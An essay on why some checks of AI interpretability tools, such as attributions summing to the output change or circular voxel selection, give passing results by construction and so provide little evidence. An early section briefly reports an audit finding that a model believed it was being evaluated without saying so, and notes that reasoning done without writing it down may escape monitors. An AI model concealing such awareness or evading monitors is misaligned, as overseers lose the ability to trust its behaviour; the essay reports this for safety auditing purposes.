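# Checks That Cannot Fail: Properties Satisfied by Construction in AI Safety Tools

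## Safety tools and what makes a result count as evidence

AI developers and auditors use software tools to find out what a model has learned, how it reaches its outputs and whether it is safe to release. They use checks to support claims about these tools, such as the claim that a tool's explanation describes what the model computes. A check can be a measurement, a test or a proof. Some checks give a good result whether or not the claim is true, because the design of the method guarantees that result. The property that such a check measures holds by construction. Treating the result as evidence produces false assurance, which is an increase in confidence that the check does not justify.

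The introductory example on the home page of Meta's *Captum*, an open-source library for explaining neural networks, applies a method called integrated gradients to a network with three inputs. The method gives each input a number meant to show how much it contributed to the output. For the first test input, the numbers are −0.5922, −1.5497 and −1.0067, which total −3.1486. The network's output changes by almost exactly the same amount, from 1 when every input is zero to about −2.149 for the test input. The library prints the difference between the two totals, about 0.0000002, so the explanation accounts for the whole change in output to within one part in ten million.

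Nobody trained this network. Its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, are the whole numbers from −4 to 4 and from −3 to 2, typed in order. Random weights would give the same 100%. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and proved that the contributions add up for practically any network, trained or not. Captum's documentation page, *Integrated Gradients*, describes the printed gap as a proxy for how accurately the software has approximated an integral. A small gap is therefore evidence that the approximation is accurate, but not that the network has learned anything for the explanation to reveal.

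### Networks, explanations and their uses

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple step, such as replacing negative results with zero. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs suit the task. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces while the network processes an input. In the Captum example, the first test input is roughly (0.30, 0.52, 0.25), and the first layer turns it into the activation (0, 0, 3.149). The second layer then computes the output as 1 − 3.149.

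A large language model produces thousands of numbers at each of many layers for every word or piece of a word it processes, and nobody can read them directly. An explanation replaces this computation with something simpler, such as a score for each input, a sentence of English, or a diagram of the few parts that seem to produce the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats every such explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler description built to answer chosen questions about the full system. Those answers can be wrong, so the people who build surrogates need ways to check them.

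The checks matter because people act on what the tools produce. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns activations into text. The AI company Anthropic used it while auditing its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The text pointed to cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and the researchers corroborated these findings by independent methods.

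A second use is monitoring. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team wants tools that inspect activations because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning may miss misbehaviour. The team also uses interpretability to investigate what a model was "thinking" during an incident.

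In October 2026 the British standards body BSI launched assurance schemes for biometric systems, language models and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). The risk-management scheme awards successful applicants a certificate and a trust mark. In a survey by the research firm Focaldata, 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside body had verified them (何, 2026, *BSI推AI驗證方案 涵蓋生物辨識、大型語言模型及風險管理*). Whether the extra trust is deserved depends on what the verifying body checked and how often a bad product would have passed.

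### Evidence as a ratio of probabilities

A result is evidence for a claim to the extent that the claim makes the result more probable than a rival hypothesis does. A rival hypothesis is a specific way for the claim to be false, under which one can predict how the check would turn out. Dividing the two probabilities gives the likelihood ratio, which statisticians also call the Bayes factor when they compare hypotheses in this way:

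likelihood ratio = P(result, if the claim is true) ÷ P(result, if the rival is true)

By Bayes' theorem, the odds on a claim after a result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio (Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022, *A Bayesian perspective on severity*). Suppose an auditor gives a tool a 50% chance of working, which is odds of 1 to 1, and the only alternative is a particular kind of failure. If working tools pass a check 90% of the time and broken ones pass it 20% of the time, the ratio is 4.5, and a pass moves the odds to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. If the pass rates are instead 99% and 95%, the ratio is about 1.04, and a pass moves the auditor from 50% to 51%.

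| Working tool passes | Broken tool passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% | 11% |
| 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 51% | 17% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% | no failure can occur |

Passing the check with the 99% pass rate provides almost no evidence, although that check looks like the more reliable of the two. The pass rate on working tools is only the numerator of the ratio. An auditor would need 37 passes of the 99%-and-95% check to learn as much as from one pass of the other, and only if the passes were independent, which repeated runs on the same tool seldom are. If a pass is certain under both hypotheses, each pass multiplies the odds by 1, so no number of passes changes the auditor's belief, whatever it was at the start.

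When half of all tools work, the weak check in the second row fails only 3% of the time, although a failure would lower the auditor's belief to 17%. The stronger check fails 45% of the time. A pass can raise belief only because a failure would have lowered it. The two possible changes, weighted by how often they occur, cancel out, so passing a check that cannot fail leaves belief unchanged.

The denominator of the ratio is harder to obtain because someone has to run the check where the claim is false. One way is to apply the tool to a network with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports this test for a popular family of scores that measure how well a generated description matches the pattern of activations it describes.

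That 2025 study found that the scores do not separate trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, from random ones. The high scores were real in both cases, but they were almost no evidence that a network had learned anything, because a network that had learned nothing was about as likely to get one (the likelihood ratio was close to 1).

A likelihood ratio compares how probable a result is under a claim and under a rival claim, so the same result can be strong evidence on one question and no evidence on another. Captum's tiny gap is evidence that the software approximated the integral well rather than taking too few steps, because too few steps would often leave a larger gap. The gap is just as likely whether the network is trained or untrained, so the ratio for that comparison is 1.

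### Risky predictions and severe tests

Karl Popper (1957) reached a similar view in the philosophy of science. In the lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, he traced his work to the autumn of 1919, when he began to ask when a theory should count as scientific. He answered that it must make predictions that could turn out to be false. As van Dongen and colleagues recount, Freud's psychoanalysis and Marx's sociology seemed to him able to fit any facts, so agreement with the facts did not support them. Einstein's general theory of relativity, however, predicted that the sun would bend starlight by a definite amount, twice the Newtonian figure, and measurements during the 1919 eclipse could have contradicted it.

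Some predictions run a greater risk of being wrong than others. Van Dongen and colleagues borrow an illustration from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which two theories predict next month's weather in Turin. One predicts rain on three days, and the other predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. A 30-day month has about a billion possible patterns of wet and dry days. The first prediction fits 4,060 of them and the second fits one, so success with the second is far more impressive. A theory that permits every pattern gains no support from whichever one occurs. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) hold interpretability research to the same standard, arguing that its methods should generate claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

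The philosopher Deborah Mayo turned Popper's idea into a requirement on tests, which she restates in *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025). Under this severity requirement, data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and the hypothesis very probably would not have passed so well if it were false. That probability is the severity of the test.

Mayo's standard example concerns water temperature. An inspector takes 100 measurements with a known spread, which gives their average a standard error of 1 degree Fahrenheit. The average is 152. If the true mean were 150, the average would fall below 152 about 98% of the time, so the claim "the mean is above 150" passes with severity 0.98. The claim "above 151" passes with severity 0.84. The claim "above 153" has a severity of only 0.16, because water at 153 degrees would usually have given an average above 152. The same calculation applies to the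 auditor's checks. If broken tools pass a check 20% of the time, a pass has severity 0.80, and if they pass 95% of the time, it has severity 0.05.

Bayesians assess evidence by the probability of the observed data under the competing hypotheses. Mayo also considers what the procedure would have done with data that were not observed. Suppose a drug trial finds no overall benefit, and a researcher searches through subgroups of patients until one appears to have improved. The likelihood ratio for "the drug helps this subgroup" may be large. Mayo gives the finding little weight if the search would probably have turned up such a subgroup even if the drug did nothing. The two accounts differ less if the Bayesian describes the result more fully, as "a search through hundreds of subgroups found one that improved", since that outcome is likely whether or not the drug works.

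They also differ over which rival claims a test must rule out. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so favours "90% of swans are white" by an infinite ratio, but it hardly tests the 90% figure, which could be wrong in many other ways. Mayo therefore wants a test to probe every way the claim could be false within the statistical model. Van Dongen and colleagues reply that severity ignores context. They argue that if the water were normally at 100 degrees, a reading of 152 would signal an emergency, but the severity for the claim "above 153" would still be 0.16. Mayo answers that 153 degrees is not well supported just because it fits the reading far better than 100 degrees does. Her objection matters especially for safety tools because they can fail in many ways, and ruling out one kind of failure does not show that a tool works.

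None of this affects a check that cannot fail, because a pass that is certain whether the claim is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a severity of 0. Van Dongen and colleagues treat severity as a property of an experiment's design, and measure a design by the expected size of the logarithm of its Bayes factor. With logarithms to base 10, that value is about 0.77 for the auditor's first check, 0.04 for the second and exactly 0 for the check that every tool passes. *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) presents the underlying principle as one that Bayesians and their critics presumably share: people are not taking evidence seriously if they have decided in advance that the hypothesis will pass even if it is false.

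## What it means for a property to hold by construction

The design of a method can fix both of the probabilities in a likelihood ratio before anyone runs a check. Take a claim about a tool, a rival hypothesis under which the claim is false, and a property that the check measures. The property holds by construction, for that claim against that rival, if the method makes it certain or nearly certain either way:

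P(property, if the claim is true) ≈ 1 and P(property, if the rival is true) ≈ 1

When a property holds by construction, a tool will have it whether or not the tool works. Finding the property therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it is almost no evidence that the tool works. A coin toss is no evidence either, but a property that holds by construction is easier to misread because it looks like a success.

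As with Captum's gap, whether a check is informative depends on the claim being tested. Some smoke alarms have a test button wired straight to the buzzer. Pressing it tests whether the battery works, because the buzzer won't sound if the battery is flat. But it doesn't test whether the sensor detects smoke, since the buzzer sounds even when the sensor is clogged.

One of two existing ideas close to this definition is the test of "discriminative validity" in *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026). A benchmark fails this test if a system without the mechanism in question can satisfy the benchmark. This standard is stricter than the definition above, since a single lucky pass by a broken system would be enough to fail the benchmark. The auditor's stronger check, which some broken tools pass, would fail this test but still provide useful evidence.

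*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the broader fault of measuring something other than what the claim is about. For example, researchers may show that a simple classifier can detect a concept from a network's activations, then report that the network uses that concept in its computation. Such a mismatched result can still be some evidence if it is more common when the claim is true, and it is worthless only when it is equally common whether the claim is true or false.

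### Four routes to a guaranteed result

A property can follow from the method's definition. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) presents an attribution method that uses a diagram of which inputs influence which others. The attributions add up to the change in the network's output whatever the diagram, so a correct total is no evidence that the diagram is right.

Developers can also train a tool to have the property. An autoencoder, for example, is a network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it. If training succeeds, the rebuilt input resembles the original, whether or not the compressed version contains anything a person would recognise as a concept.

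A third way a property can hold by construction is that the method can pick from so many possible answers that one of them always passes. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues give an example in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. If 100 data points in a 100-dimensional space are split into two groups, some flat boundary always separates the groups perfectly, even if both come from the same distribution.

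Finally, a check and the thing it checks may come from the same source and so contain the same errors. For example, if a programmer saves a program's outputs and later uses them as the answer key, the program will get full marks even if it has bugs.

Only a property that follows from the definition is a tautology, which no state of the world could make false. The other guarantees depend on circumstances. Training can stall, a randomized program may give different answers on different runs, and a method flexible enough to fit any small dataset may fail to fit a larger one. For example, if coin flips assign points to two groups, a flat boundary in 100 dimensions can always separate the groups when there are 100 points. It can do so half the time with 202 points, and less than once in a hundred million attempts with 300. Perfect separation is therefore no evidence of a real difference between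 the groups with 100 points, but very strong evidence with 300, provided that nobody chose the dimensions after looking at the groups.

Researchers have a similar freedom in how they analyse a network. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven analysis choices in studies of circuits, the small sets of components that seem to produce a behaviour. Even two options per choice would give 128 possible analyses. The paper warns that this freedom can make an explanation seem stable, because a researcher can settle on analyses that happen to agree.

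A large reconstruction error, meaning a large difference between an original and its rebuilt version, shows that something has gone wrong, but the error can also be small when the claim is false. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations of AI systems, excludes a measure based on rebuilding the input for this reason. An "explanation" that returned the input, or an outline of the shapes in it, would score well on the measure and explain very little.

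### Neighbouring ideas

A statement is vacuously true if there is nothing for it to apply to. "Staff answered every alarm within a minute" is vacuously true for a year when no alarm rang, and a formal specification can be true in the same way. Many properties that hold by construction are not vacuous. For example, an attribution method produces numbers that do add up to the right total, but people draw the wrong conclusions from that total.

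Popper objected to unfalsifiable hypotheses, which no observation could count against and which need rewording before they can be tested. Lee and colleagues pass on a related warning about explanations that merely redescribe a model's behaviour, such as "the network labels this photo a cat because it tends to recognise cats". By contrast, "the network relies on the ears" is falsifiable, because someone could blur the ears and see whether the label changes. If its supporters point only to attributions that sum to the right total, they have not tested the claim and need a different check.

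Goodhart's law, in its usual form, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, exam results may reflect what pupils know until schools start drilling them for the exam. The likelihood ratio of a good result starts well above 1 and falls as the drilling spreads. A property that follows from a method's definition doesn't go through this decline, because it was never informative about the claim. Training a tool directly on the measure later used to evaluate it is closer to Goodhart's case, but the likelihood ratio has finished falling before the tool's first evaluation.

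Kalaitzidis distinguishes Goodhart's law, in which a measure gradually stops tracking a fixed goal, from a further problem with AI benchmarks. When one benchmark is dominant, the goal itself can shift, as researchers come to understand a capability as whatever the benchmark detects. The benchmark then looks valid partly because researchers are using it to define the capability.

Overfitting means fitting the noise in a particular set of data. It is a common result of freedom of choice, and the boundary in 100 dimensions is an extreme case. Testing on data that the method has not seen is a familiar safeguard, and it exposes overfitting because a boundary fitted to noise will sort new points no better than chance. But it cannot reveal that a property follows from a definition, since the attributions would add up just as well on a million new inputs.

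### Circular analysis in brain imaging

The fullest debate about guaranteed results took place in neuroscience. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen in tens or hundreds of thousands of small blocks of the brain, called voxels, while a person performs tasks in a scanner. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* that many studies reported stronger correlations between brain activity and personality than their instruments should have allowed.

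Measurement error limits the expected correlation between two measures. The estimated reliability is about 0.8 for personality questionnaires and about 0.7 for scans, where 1 is perfect. Even a perfect underlying relationship would then produce an expected correlation of √(0.8 × 0.7), or just under 0.75. Published correlations often exceeded this, and one reached 0.96.

The researchers behind 55 articles were asked how they had calculated their correlations, and those behind 53 gave details. In 28 of the 53, they had searched for voxels whose activity correlated with the behavioural score, then used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels.

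Vul and colleagues tested this procedure on noise by simulating 1,000 experiments. Each had 10 subjects, with unrelated random numbers for the activity of 10,000 voxels and for a behavioural score. They kept the voxels that correlated positively with the score at a significance level of 0.01. With 10 subjects, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to qualify, and dozens do by chance in each experiment. The average activity of the chosen voxels therefore correlated very highly with the score, and the scatterplots looked convincing.

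To show that the problem was not limited to brain data, one study compared temperatures on Adak Island in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 financial instruments over ten trading days. Averaging only the strongest matches gave a correlation of −0.87.

This differs from the better-known problem of multiple comparisons, in which running thousands of tests produces some false alarms. Researchers can make false alarms rare by raising the threshold, but this does not correct the size of the correlation they report for the voxels that passed. A higher threshold admits only voxels with more extreme values.

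Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed that a circular check can give the same result whether or not an effect exists. In their experiment, volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected voxels using all the data, trained a classifier on half the scanning runs and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified both the category of object and the type of judgement with more than 90% accuracy. The researchers got equivalent results when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

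They then removed the test data from the selection step. Accuracy on the random numbers fell to 50%, which is chance. On the brain data, accuracy for judgement type also fell to chance, while accuracy for object category fell to about 75% and remained statistically significant. The voxels did carry information about the objects, but the original scores were not evidence of this, because they were equally high for the judgements, for which accuracy was at chance in the corrected analysis.

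Circularity is often milder than this. In another simulation, the selected region really was active, and two conditions affected it equally. A circular test comparing the conditions reported a significant difference in 20 of 100 runs, while a sound test would have done so in about 5. A significant result from such a test is still evidence, but weaker than it appears. A circular analysis makes a property hold by construction only when the selection is free enough to produce the result nearly every time.

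Researchers disagreed about how much damage the practice had done. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 of the 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, but did not think all of these papers were wrong in their main claims. Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but blamed the combination of small samples and strict thresholds instead. If so, the inflation might be even worse than it first appeared.

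Vul and Kriegeskorte later worked out what they agreed on with Lindquist and two other researchers in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. They concluded that slight distortions were common and severe errors less so. They agreed that drawing statistical inferences from a circular analysis is never acceptable, but still disagreed about whether papers should ever print circular estimates of effect size.

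The standard remedy is to select voxels with one part of the data and measure the effect with another. But using the same data for both is not always a mistake, and *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* gives examples where it is acceptable. Kriegeskorte and colleagues had criticised only cases where the selection would influence the result even if there were no real effect. Choosing voxels by their position in the brain, for example, avoids this problem because it does not favour any particular correlation.

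### Hard cases

By definition, integrated gradients satisfies completeness, the property that attributions sum to the change in output. A completeness check can still fail because the definition contains an integral, which software approximates by adding up a limited number of steps. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that any gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output equals the error in this approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to compare the two values and use more steps if they do not roughly match.

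Checks of this kind also catch programming faults. SHAP, a widely used attribution library, can verify that its values add up to the model's output, and its documentation recommends the option for catching "potential unforeseen errors". SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list a March 2025 fix for a failure of this check involving an integer overflow, in which a number too large for its reserved space wraps round to a small one. Because the theorem is exact, correct software will produce matching totals, so a mismatch points to a fault in the software.

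Double-entry bookkeeping works on the same principle. Bookkeepers record every transaction twice, once as a debit and once as a credit, so the two columns must balance. An imbalance reveals an arithmetic error or a missing entry. But an invented sale leaves the columns balanced, because the fraudster enters it on both sides.

A matching total is a limited test even of the arithmetic, because one attribution may be too high and another too low by the same amount. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides a change in output among paths through a network. The error in the total was already below 1% of the change at the smallest number of steps tried. The paper also compares each path's contribution with its value at 512 steps, which would expose errors that cancel out in the sum.

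Memory safety is a harder case for the definition, because engineers want it to hold by construction. The compiler for the programming language Rust rejects programs that might use a piece of memory after releasing it. Any program it accepts is free of that fault, as long as the compiler is correct and the programmer has not switched off its protections. This guarantee is useful and gives no false assurance, because the guaranteed property is exactly the one claimed. A further check would have nothing to distinguish, because the design has already ruled out the possibility that the program has the fault.

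A design guarantee makes a claim true, whereas evidence helps someone decide whether it is true. Problems arise when people offer a guarantee of one property as evidence of another. A memory-safe program can still send every password it holds to a stranger, so memory safety is little reason to think a program protects secrets. Scanning a thousand memory-safe programs and finding no memory faults adds little to what the design already established, although the scan might reveal a bug in the compiler.

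The last case is a necessary condition that nearly everything meets. An explanation in English must be intelligible to be correct, but language models write intelligible sentences whether or not the content is accurate. If every correct explanation and 98% of incorrect ones are intelligible, passing has a likelihood ratio of about 1.02, which barely raises the odds that an explanation is correct. A pass is strong evidence only if most incorrect explanations would fail. The check is still worth running if it takes little effort, because it removes a few bad explanations.

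This example also shows that the definition has no exact cutoff. A pass rate of 98% among incorrect explanations counts as "nearly certain", but many people would hesitate to use the phrase at 80%. The choice of cutoff matters little, because the likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence whether or not a check meets the definition.

The ratio depends on the claim, so it is useful to ask which claims a check can test. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) applies this question to image classifiers whose training also shapes their explanations. Higher localisation scores showed that the explanations more closely matched the region a person had marked in the image, but not that the model relied more on that region. Three other measures, which track how the model's output responds to changes in the image, gave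 conflicting results about which of two models was better. The paper recommends reporting such conflicts and limiting each claim to the property the test measured.

### If every proof is a tautology

A logician might object that tautologies are not useless, because every valid proof is one. If a proof is valid, the statement "if these premises are true, then this conclusion is true" cannot be false, and mathematics consists of such statements.

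Proofs are useful partly because people do not see everything that follows from what they already accept. The completeness theorem was informative to anyone who did not know that attributions could be made to add up exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could think of no experiment that would separate the faults of an attribution method from those of the network or the altered data, and they wanted to rule out one source of error by proof. But once a reader accepts the theorem, matching totals on another network add no support to it.

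Proofs also connect what people can measure to what they want to know. A carpenter can check a corner by marking 3 feet along one wall and 4 feet along the other, then measuring the distance between the marks. If it is 5 feet, geometry guarantees that the corner is square. This check can fail, because a crooked corner would give a different distance. If the carpenter instead calculated the distance from the two sides using Pythagoras' theorem, the result would be 5 feet even at a crooked corner.

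## Attributions that add up to the output

The completeness theorem follows from how the methods define an attribution.

Take a model f that turns p features, x₁ to x_p, into one number, such as a credit score. A baseline x′ is a reference input that stands for missing information. For images it is often a black picture. An attribution method takes the model, the input and the baseline, and returns a number φⱼ for each feature j. Two properties matter here:

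Completeness: φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_p = f(x) − f(x′)

Linearity: if f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p), then φⱼ equals the attribution that feature j would get from fⱼ alone

If the baseline is a collection of inputs, such as the training data, f(x′) stands for the average output over the collection. This form of linearity comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) and applies only to models whose features do not interact. The two most widely used methods, integrated gradients and SHAP, have both properties.

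### Why the total always matches

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input. At each point on the line it measures how steeply the output responds to each feature. It then multiplies a feature's average slope by the distance that the feature has moved:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂ⱼf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here ∂ⱼf is the slope of the output with respect to feature j, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. To see that the attributions add up, write g(α) for the output at each point on the line, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule,

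g′(α) = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∂ⱼf(x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), which is the change in output.

The derivation only requires the function to be smooth enough along the line, so it applies to untrained networks such as Captum's as well as to trained ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call completeness "a theorem about the method, not a hypothesis about a particular dataset". Sundararajan and colleagues point out that any smooth path from the baseline to the input, straight or not, gives the same total, though usually different attributions.

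The original theorem defined "smooth enough" as having slopes almost everywhere, which is slightly too weak. The function max(x₁, x₂) has slopes everywhere except where the two features are equal, but the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists entirely of those points. Bilodeau and colleagues give a corrected condition that requires slopes at almost every point of the path itself, and so excludes this case.

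SHAP reaches the same total by another route. It uses Shapley values, which economists developed to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players. Starting from the baseline, one switches the features to their actual values one at a time and credits each with the change in output that follows. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

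φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have their actual values and the others come from the baseline. Within any one order, each step begins where the last one ended, so the credits add up to the whole change in output from baseline to input. The average over all orders therefore has the same total. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy.

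Calculating exact Shapley values for p features can require 2^p combinations of features, so software usually estimates the values. Kernel SHAP, one of the estimators Lundberg and Lee propose, fits a linear model to the outputs for various combinations. It gives infinite weight to the combination with no features and the combination with all of them, which forces the fitted values to add up correctly. The total will match even if the software has sampled too few combinations and the individual values are badly wrong. A matching total is therefore no evidence that the approximation is good, unlike Captum's small gap.

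Checking the total also doesn't show which method to use. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two features, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1, and integrated gradients attributes all of the rise to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller feature all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature ½, because in either order the output rises only when the second feature is switched on. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and the paper calls the choice between them somewhat subjective.

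### Two models with the same attribution

Even if a matching total is uninformative, users could still learn something useful from the individual attributions, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. The simplest test of this idea is a model with one feature, where completeness alone determines the attribution.

Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

f(x) = x

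g(x) = 3x − 2x²

f and g both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give x an attribution of 1 in both. But the slope at the input is +1 for f and −1 for g, whose output peaks at x = 0.75. If x were an applicant's income and the output a credit score, raising x from 1 to 1.1 would raise the score to 1.1 under f but lower it to 0.88 under g.

If the two candidate models are "more income would help this applicant" and "more income would hurt", an attribution of 1 is therefore equally likely under both. Integrated gradients averages g's slopes, which run from +3 at the baseline to −1 at the input. The average is +1, which hides the change of sign.

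### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output behaves as feature j moves within a distance δ of its current value, with the other features fixed. The user looks at the attributions and applies any rule, possibly a randomized one, to choose between two candidate behaviours, such as "rises" and "falls".

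The rule's specificity is the probability that it keeps "rises" when the output rises, and its sensitivity is the probability that it chooses "falls" when the output falls. Each is the worst case over all models in the class with that behavior.

The theorem makes two assumptions. One is that the feature can take values beyond the neighbourhood of width δ on either side, and that the baseline has some probability of lying out there. The other is that the class of models is rich enough. For each candidate behaviour, it must contain the models that behave that way inside the neighbourhood and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, can represent any function made of linear pieces if they are large enough. Under these assumptions, every method that is complete and linear satisfies

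specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing "falls" 30% of the time without looking at the model gives a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which reaches this limit. So no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

The proof shows that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model in the class has both. It constructs a model whose output depends on a single feature j. Linearity reduces the problem to that feature, and completeness then makes the attribution equal to the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. The behaviour near the input is fixed, but the model can be adjusted elsewhere until the baseline average gives the desired attribution.

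The tilting is easy with one feature. Suppose the baseline stays at 0 and the input at 1, every model outputs 1 at the input, and the slope is fixed at +1 or −1 for inputs between 0.8 and 1.2. The table gives the slope over inputs from 0 to 0.8 that produces each attribution.

| Attribution of x | Outer slope if the output rises near the input | Outer slope if it falls near the input |
|---|---|---|
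| −5 | −6.5 | −6 |
| 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 12.25 | 12.75 |

Suppose the user's rule returns "falls" with probability h when the attribution is 0. Of the two models with attribution 0, the rising one limits the rule's specificity to 1 − h and the falling one limits its sensitivity to h, so sensitivity and specificity cannot add up to more than 1.

The same argument applies to two tasks that people use attributions for. In algorithmic recourse, someone wants to know which way to change a feature to get a better decision, but a positive attribution doesn't guarantee that raising the feature will help. In spurious-feature detection, an auditor checks whether the output depends on something it shouldn't, such as a watermark on an X-ray, and a zero attribution doesn't rule that out.

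A worst-case theorem does not show how often the attributions mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues address this using the much simpler polynomials axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and at least 2, and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At the input 1, the slope is positive when a exceeds 1/n. The attribution is positive only when a exceeds 1/(1 − m), where m is the average of Xⁿ over the baseline. If m is between ½ and 1, the signs disagree at least whenever a is between ½ and 2, which happens about 29% of the time. The paper states a lower bound of one quarter.

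That calculation also needs the baseline values to average zero, but the statement of the result omits this condition. With n = 2 and a baseline split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, the sign is wrong about 31% of the time. Fixing the baseline at 0.8 leaves m unchanged, but the sign is then wrong only about 2% of the time, because the baseline is close to the input and the slope has less room to change between them.

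### Tests on trained networks

Training might never produce the awkward models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets. Five were tables of data on wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone. The other three contained small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10).

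For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and drew 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of the example for each feature they tested, moved the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. On the recourse task, the right answer was the direction that gave the higher average output. On the spurious-feature task, it was whether the output varied more than in 80% of comparison cases. They then tested whether the attributions predicted these answers, using sign and size for recourse and size alone for spurious features.

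SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline that set every feature to zero than with one that set each feature to its minimum, and the method provides no way to tell in advance which baseline will suit a task.

The comparison included three methods that use only the model's behavior near the input. The gradient is the slope of the model's output at the input, SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and LIME fits a linear model to the outputs near the input. None of them is complete, but they did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks. On images, all the methods were close to guessing.

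These tasks favour local methods because both test the effect of a small change in a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients compare the input with a baseline that may be far from it, so their attributions can be correct answers to a different question. The experiments also used small networks and only 20 steps for integrated gradients, the minimum Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. Still, the results are strong evidence against assuming that ordinary training removes the problem.

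The experiments also suggest a more direct method, changing the feature and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a ten-pixel watermark and assuming a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect a model sensitive to the watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

### Randomising the weights

In an earlier paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attributions for image classifiers depend at all on what the network has learned. Researchers usually display these attributions as a picture called a saliency map. In one test, the team replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they shuffled the training labels, so that a network could only memorise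 them, and trained a new network on the result.

The gradient's maps changed a great deal, as did those from GradCAM, a method based on slopes at the last convolutional layer. But maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter with no trained model.

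Integrated gradients gave a mixed result when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks. The ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions also stayed similar. But when they included the signs of the attributions, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

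The outline survives because the formula multiplies each pixel's slope by (xⱼ − x′ⱼ). With a black baseline, this factor is large for bright pixels and zero for black ones, so black pixels get zero attribution whatever the weights. A white digit on a black background will therefore show up in the map of any network that responds to the digit's pixels. At least for such images, the map's resemblance to the object also holds by construction, and it is more persuasive than a matching total because people can see it.

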